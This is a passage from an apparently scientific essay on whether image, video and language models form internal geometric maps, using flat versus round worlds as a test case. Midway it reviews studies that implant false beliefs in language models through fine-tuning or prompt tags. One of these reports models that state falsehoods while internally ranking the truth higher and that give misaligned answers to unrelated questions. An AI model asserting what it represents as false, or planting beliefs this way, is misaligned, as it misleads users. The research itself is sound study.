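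Changing the plane did not turn the generated view. Ding calculated the noise from which PixArt-α would redraw each of several test pictures, then set the plane to a direction 90 or 180 degrees away throughout the redrawing. In the eight cases where the unedited redrawing worked, the edits changed the balls' material, the shadows and the floor's texture, but moved the viewpoint by at most 7 degrees.

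According to Ding, the edits failed because they affected only the parts of the activations that correspond to the balls, while the floor, shadows and background also determine the viewpoint. Ding had also calculated the starting noise to reproduce the original view, which counteracted the edits. The failure therefore doesn't prove that PixArt-α has no internal viewpoint, but these results don't show that the model uses this plane to set one.

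### Geometric errors in generated pictures and videos

Generators' own output is evidence too, because pictures of three-dimensional scenes obey strict rules. Take a straight line that passes through the point (X, Y, Z) in the direction (a, b, c). A point at distance t along it appears in the picture at

( f(X + ta)/(Z + tc), f(Y + tb)/(Z + tc) ),

which approaches (fa/c, fb/c) as t grows. The limit doesn't depend on X, Y or Z, so all lines parallel to this one must head for the same vanishing point.

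*ControlVP* (2025) shows buildings drawn by DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1 whose parallel edges converge at several points. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, had already found that such errors are systematic. Their classifiers could tell generated pictures from real ones by perspective, lines or shadows alone, without access to the pixels. All these image models are now several generations old.

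In video, every frame also has to show the same scene. *Measuring 3D Spatial Geometric Consistency in Dynamic Video Generation* (Dou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checks this by estimating the camera's movement separately from different regions of the picture. In a real video of a still scene, these estimates match, but in generated videos they often differ. Some errors are visible without measurement. *Quantitative Video World Model Evaluation for Geometric-Consistency* (2026) describes videos from Google's Veo 3.1-Fast in which the front and back of an object appear to swap places partway through.

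In October 2026, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, reported tests of 27 recent systems. The tests ask a system to start from a picture, move the camera away to explore, and then return. The researchers scored each system from 0 to 100 on three aspects of consistency:

- whether the original scene was still the same
- whether scenery that the system had invented looked the same on a second visit
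- whether all the frames fitted a single three-dimensional scene

The best scores were 75, 70 and 75, from three different systems. Google's Genie 3 scored 61, 54 and 61. In one example, several systems misplaced a cabinet and a lamp relative to each other.

Systems without direct camera control averaged 70 on the third aspect, while the other systems averaged 60. But they were much worse at following the requested path. Part of their advantage may come from moving the camera less, which makes contradictions less likely.

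Good consistency sometimes comes from geometry built into a model rather than from learning. Of the five world models with the highest overall scores, three store explicit geometry. One of them, Gen3C, keeps a three-dimensional record of the scene and uses renderings of it to guide each new view. But models can also do well without built-in geometry. SolarWM-H3, which had the highest overall score, has none, and neither does HY-WorldPlay, which had the most self-consistent scenes of any world model.

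These errors are compatible with the success of the probes on WAN. Huang and colleagues fed the networks real videos, whose geometry was already consistent, so a network only had to encode it. To generate a video, a network has to create a scene and keep its geometry consistent throughout. Like the taxi network that had a good map of Manhattan, a video generator can have useful internal geometry and still produce some steps that are inconsistent with it.

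None of these studies trained image networks on flat and curved worlds that were otherwise the same. Nicollier and colleagues used pictures from a flat world and a spherical one, but they chose the shape of the networks' internal representations in advance. A matched experiment with ordinary scenery would need a very small planet. If its radius were about 6 km, the horizon seen from standing height would drop by five pixels, which a network might be able to detect.

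## What would a network learn from text that describes a flat Earth?

A book that says the Earth is flat can still contain travel times that fit only a globe. Many flat-Earth writers use a map that shows the Earth as a disc with the North Pole at its centre. On that map, Sydney and Santiago are about 25,700 km apart, and an airliner flying at 900 km/h would need more than 28 hours to travel between them. On the globe the distance is about 11,300 km, and the real flight takes less than half that time. If the author copied the flight time from a timetable, the book would contain evidence for a globe.

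Seasons and time zones are also evidence against a flat Earth. In late December the Sun doesn't set anywhere near the South Pole. On the disc, that region is the entire outer rim, so the Sun would have to light the whole rim and leave the centre dark. If the Sun were distant, noon would come everywhere on the disc at the same moment, and there would be no need for time zones. Some flat-Earth writers therefore describe a small Sun that circles a few thousand kilometres overhead, but such a Sun would never set. At a height of 5,000 km, it would still be 14 degrees above the horizon for someone 20,000 km from the point beneath it.

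Text about the Earth can assert one geometry and imply another. The asserted geometry is the shape its sentences state, and the implied geometry is the shape that fits its distances, routes, seasons and time zones. Very little data can be enough to determine the implied shape, since the distances among a pole and four places on the equator rule out every flat map. But a flat-Earth book that mentions only short journeys implies almost nothing about the Earth's shape.

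In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked Zephyr, a small open model, for a story in which the Earth is "a single infinite plane". Some of its details don't fit that premise. The heroes gather proof "from all corners of the globe" and cite the fact that stars change position with latitude, which is an old argument for a round Earth. "Corners of the globe" is an idiom, so it's weak evidence. More importantly, the story contains no distances. A network trained on many such stories would learn to write that the Earth is flat, but it would have no flat-Earth distances to learn from.

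Training does not force a network to reconcile text that describes a flat Earth with travel distances that imply a round one. The network can learn to complete "the Earth is" with "flat" and also learn the correct flight time to Santiago. The important question is whether learning distances changes the shape it gives for the Earth, or vice versa.

### From distances to a statement

Training on distances can change a model's answers, at least when the answer is something it has already learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained the finished model further) on about 5,000 records for each city. Most records gave the distance or compass direction between the coded city and one of 500 known cities, all at least 2,000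 km away. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result.

No record named a hidden city, but the models gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average when asked directly. They also gave a typical local food a probability of 57 percent when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. When the researchers put up to 200 of the records in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training it on them, its answers were no better than the baseline.

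The models probably didn't work out the position of an unknown place. GPT-3.5 had read a great deal about Paris, and treating the code as another name for Paris would improve its predictions for all 5,000 records. In trials with Ankara as the hidden city, the models answered Istanbul, even when the records included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models were also less accurate at predicting distances to cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, so a model could name Paris and still misjudge how far it is from London. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any they had trained on.

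The records mix two geometries. The distances follow the surface of the globe, but the directions are those of the Mercator projection, a flat map. The shortest route from Tokyo to New York starts out towards the north-north-east, while on a Mercator map cut in the Pacific, New York is far to the west of Tokyo. The models still learned both from fine-tuning on this mixture, perhaps because the direction questions named the projection. Their typical error for distances was 283 km, and their accuracy for directions was perfect.

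### Training on pre-Copernican astronomy

Training on old books tests the opposite influence, that of a text's claims on a model's output. De Bernardis (2026) tested this for the Earth's motion in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*. He trained a small transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on 2,851 Project Gutenberg documents, after filtering out passages about modern astronomy. He then trained it further on translations of works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest*. He also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been trained on modern astronomy, on the same translations.

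Each model continued 112 unfinished sentences, most of them in an old-fashioned style. One began "The planets are sometimes seen to move contrary to their former progress". Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each continuation by the position it took and its style of explanation. An explanation counted as old-style if it used devices such as celestial spheres and epicycles.

The small model mostly wrote half-coherent text. Training it on the old astronomy raised the share of ambiguous continuations from 41 to 55 percent and lowered the share that put the Earth at rest or at the centre from 3.3 to 1.9 percent. The larger model changed more.

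| Qwen2.5-7B | Old-style explanation | Earth at rest or central | Earth moves | Earth at rest or central, among old-style answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31% | 8% | 21% | 24% |
| After 500 steps | 65% | 15% | 5% | 23% |
| After 1,000 steps | 65% | 16% | 3% | 24% |

De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mainly changed how often the model wrote like a medieval astronomer. When the model did write that way, it was no more likely than before fine-tuning to put the Earth at the centre, as the last column shows.

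The model also stated the modern view less often after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, 12.7 percent of its old-style answers described a moving Earth. If only the style had changed, at least 8 percent of all answers would still have done so afterwards (0.127 × 0.65), but only 3 percent did. For prompts about astronomy, the share describing a moving Earth fell from 41 to 4 percent. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's stated position, mostly from the modern view to no clear view.

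The labels are also rough. The judge counted one continuation as Earth-centred even though it attributed the idea to "the common people", who know of it "only by hearsay". It counted another as Sun-centred because the text described the Earth turning on its axis, which an Earth at the centre of the universe could also do. De Bernardis repeated the grading with stricter definitions, and the share in the last column was again stable, at 32 to 33 percent. But the same judge applied both sets of definitions, and De Bernardis reports no comparison with human graders.

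The experiment can't show what a model would learn about shape, because Aristotle, Ptolemy and many of the other authors thought the Earth was a sphere. Motion is also harder to infer from data than shape is. A table of distances can show that a world isn't flat, but a table of planetary positions can't show whether the Earth moves. The planets appear in the same places in the sky in Copernicus's system as in Tycho Brahe's, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth and carries the planets with it.

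### How deeply can training implant a false fact?

Modern language models are trained on far more text about a round Earth than a flat one, so fine-tuning one on flat-Earth books means implanting a claim that contradicts most of its earlier training on the subject. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply fine-tuning can implant false facts in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false facts, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, written as if the fact were true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on one set at a time. Then they tested whether the model used the fact in tasks several steps removed from it, whether it defended the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the false statement resembled those for true ones.

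Plausible facts passed most of these tests, but models were inconsistent about facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model fine-tuned on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square used this false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A flat Earth is at least as implausible, so a model fine-tuned on it would probably also call the Earth flat in some contexts and reject the idea in others.

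The most effective documents stated the fact directly and agreed with one another. Realism and the apparent authority of the sources mattered much less. Using a wide variety of documents hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it helped the model use the fact when answering indirect ones. Real flat-Earth writing is inconsistent, since some authors describe a disc and others an infinite plane, and many presumably take their distances from ordinary atlases. Slocum and colleagues had to decide the consequences of each false fact in advance by writing several paragraphs about a world where it was true. These included whether a false account of gravity would change the length of the year, and for a flat Earth they would include how long the flight from Sydney takes.

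The way researchers present a fact also affects how deeply a model adopts it. In November 2026, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 facts in two ways. They generated one set of answers by instructing a model to assert the false version, and the other by describing a world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before training. A probe then scored how true various statements looked from the model's activations:

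surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / spread of scores for unrelated text

Every trained model output the false version. After training on the coherent world, surviving belief was below zero for most facts, meaning that the false version now scored as truer than the real one in the model's activations. Surviving belief was generally higher after training on the instructed assertions, so more of those models output the false version while the real one still scored as truer in their activations. Such a model could output that the Earth is flat even though "round" still scored as more likely to be true.

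In the same study, models trained on wrong answers to trivia, mathematics and other questions gave wrong answers in their own words but still tended to choose the correct ones in multiple-choice tests. The training also led models to give harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and the more a model still favoured correct answers, the more often this happened. Training a flat-Earth model could have the same side effect.

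A model can also learn to accept false facts from its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. When they put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without citing the prompt 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. A readout of the activations contained hardly any words such as "false" or "wrong", although the model abandoned the fact more easily when challenged than one trained on a single fact. Researchers could use this method to switch one model between "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round" and see whether its distances changed.

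The probes in these three studies measured whether a model represented a statement as true. None of the studies tested whether an implanted fact changes an internal map. "The Earth is flat" could therefore pass all of their tests without any change in the model's representations of cities.

### A two-by-two experiment

No published study appears to have trained matched language models on flat and round worlds and compared their activations. Park used a flat world, and Dayton and colleagues compared flat and curved surfaces only by prediction error. Nobody has run the experiment proposed below.

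Researchers could train networks from scratch on four versions of a text about an invented planet, Tarn, with 5,000 places whose names give no clue to their location. Two versions would describe Tarn as flat and two as round. In each pair, one version would give distances that fit a globe, and the other would give distances that fit a latitude–longitude chart with an edge in an ocean. Everything else should match, including the places' coordinates, the wording, the number of sentences and the average distance. Each version needs several training runs from different random starting weights, because individual networks vary.

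A network trained from scratch would start without the meanings of "flat" and "round", so all four networks should also be trained on text about several hundred smaller worlds. Half of these worlds should be flat and half round, and their descriptions should match their distances, so that only Tarn's description can be wrong.

The training text should leave out every distance between places near one edge of the chart and places near the opposite edge. As a control, it should also leave out distances across an equally wide strip in the middle. Researchers could then make four measurements:

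- Dominant dimensions. Compute the principal components of the places' activations, as Berdnikov and Liokumovich did for the stars. If the places are evenly spread, a globe should give three leading components of about equal size, followed by a group of five. A chart should give a different pattern, led by longitude.
- Held-out distances. Ask how far apart two places on opposite sides of the seam are. For places 10 degrees apart near the equator, the answer is about 1,100 km on the globe and more than 20,000 km on the chart.
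- Edits. Move a place at the edge 10 degrees east, using a rule fitted in the middle of the map, and ask for its distances to other places.
- Direct questions. Ask whether Tarn is flat or round, in free text and as a multiple-choice question. Also ask questions that the training text never raises, such as whether a ship that keeps sailing east will come home.

The two networks trained on text whose descriptions match its distances provide baselines for how flat and round maps look under these measurements. The two trained on text whose descriptions and distances conflict let us distinguish between the hypotheses.

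| Hypothesis | Described as flat, distances fit a globe | Described as round, distances fit a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Distances form the map, and the description is a separate fact | Short distances across the seam; globe pattern; edits cross the seam; answers "flat" | Long distances across the seam; chart pattern; edits stop at the edge; answers "round" |
| The description shapes the map | Long distances; chart pattern; edits stop at the edge; answers "flat" | Short distances; globe pattern; edits cross the seam; answers "round" |
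| Distances form the map and also affect what the network states | Short distances; globe pattern; edits cross the seam; the ship comes home | Long distances; chart pattern; edits stop at the edge; the ship doesn't come home |
| There is no map, only memorised distances | Poor guesses for all held-out distances; no clear pattern; edits have no consistent effect; answers "flat" | The same, but answers "round" |

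The held-out distances matter more than the leading components, because a network can calculate globe distances from a stored chart.

The first hypothesis seems the most likely. A map that fits the distances in the training data helps a network predict all of them, while the description of Tarn doesn't help. The fine-tuned models that gave a false answer but still ranked the true one higher also suggest that a network can learn a statement without changing much else. But GPT-3.5 inferred a city's name from distances, which is a reason to take the third hypothesis seriously. Training two more networks, one on each set of distances, without any description of Tarn's shape would test it directly. If they could correctly identify whether Tarn is flat or round, they must have inferred it from the distances.

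The second hypothesis needs a fairer test, because a full set of distances leaves little room for the description to affect the map. Suppose instead that all of Tarn's places are within 5 degrees of the equator, and that the text gives only distances under 2,000 km, none of them across the seam. A globe and a flat chart then agree on every distance to within about half a percent, so researchers could give both networks the same distances. Only the description would indicate whether the two ends of the strip meet. The description would have changed the map if the network that read "round" put two places on either side of the seam 1,100 km apart and the one that read "flat" put them 39,000 km apart.
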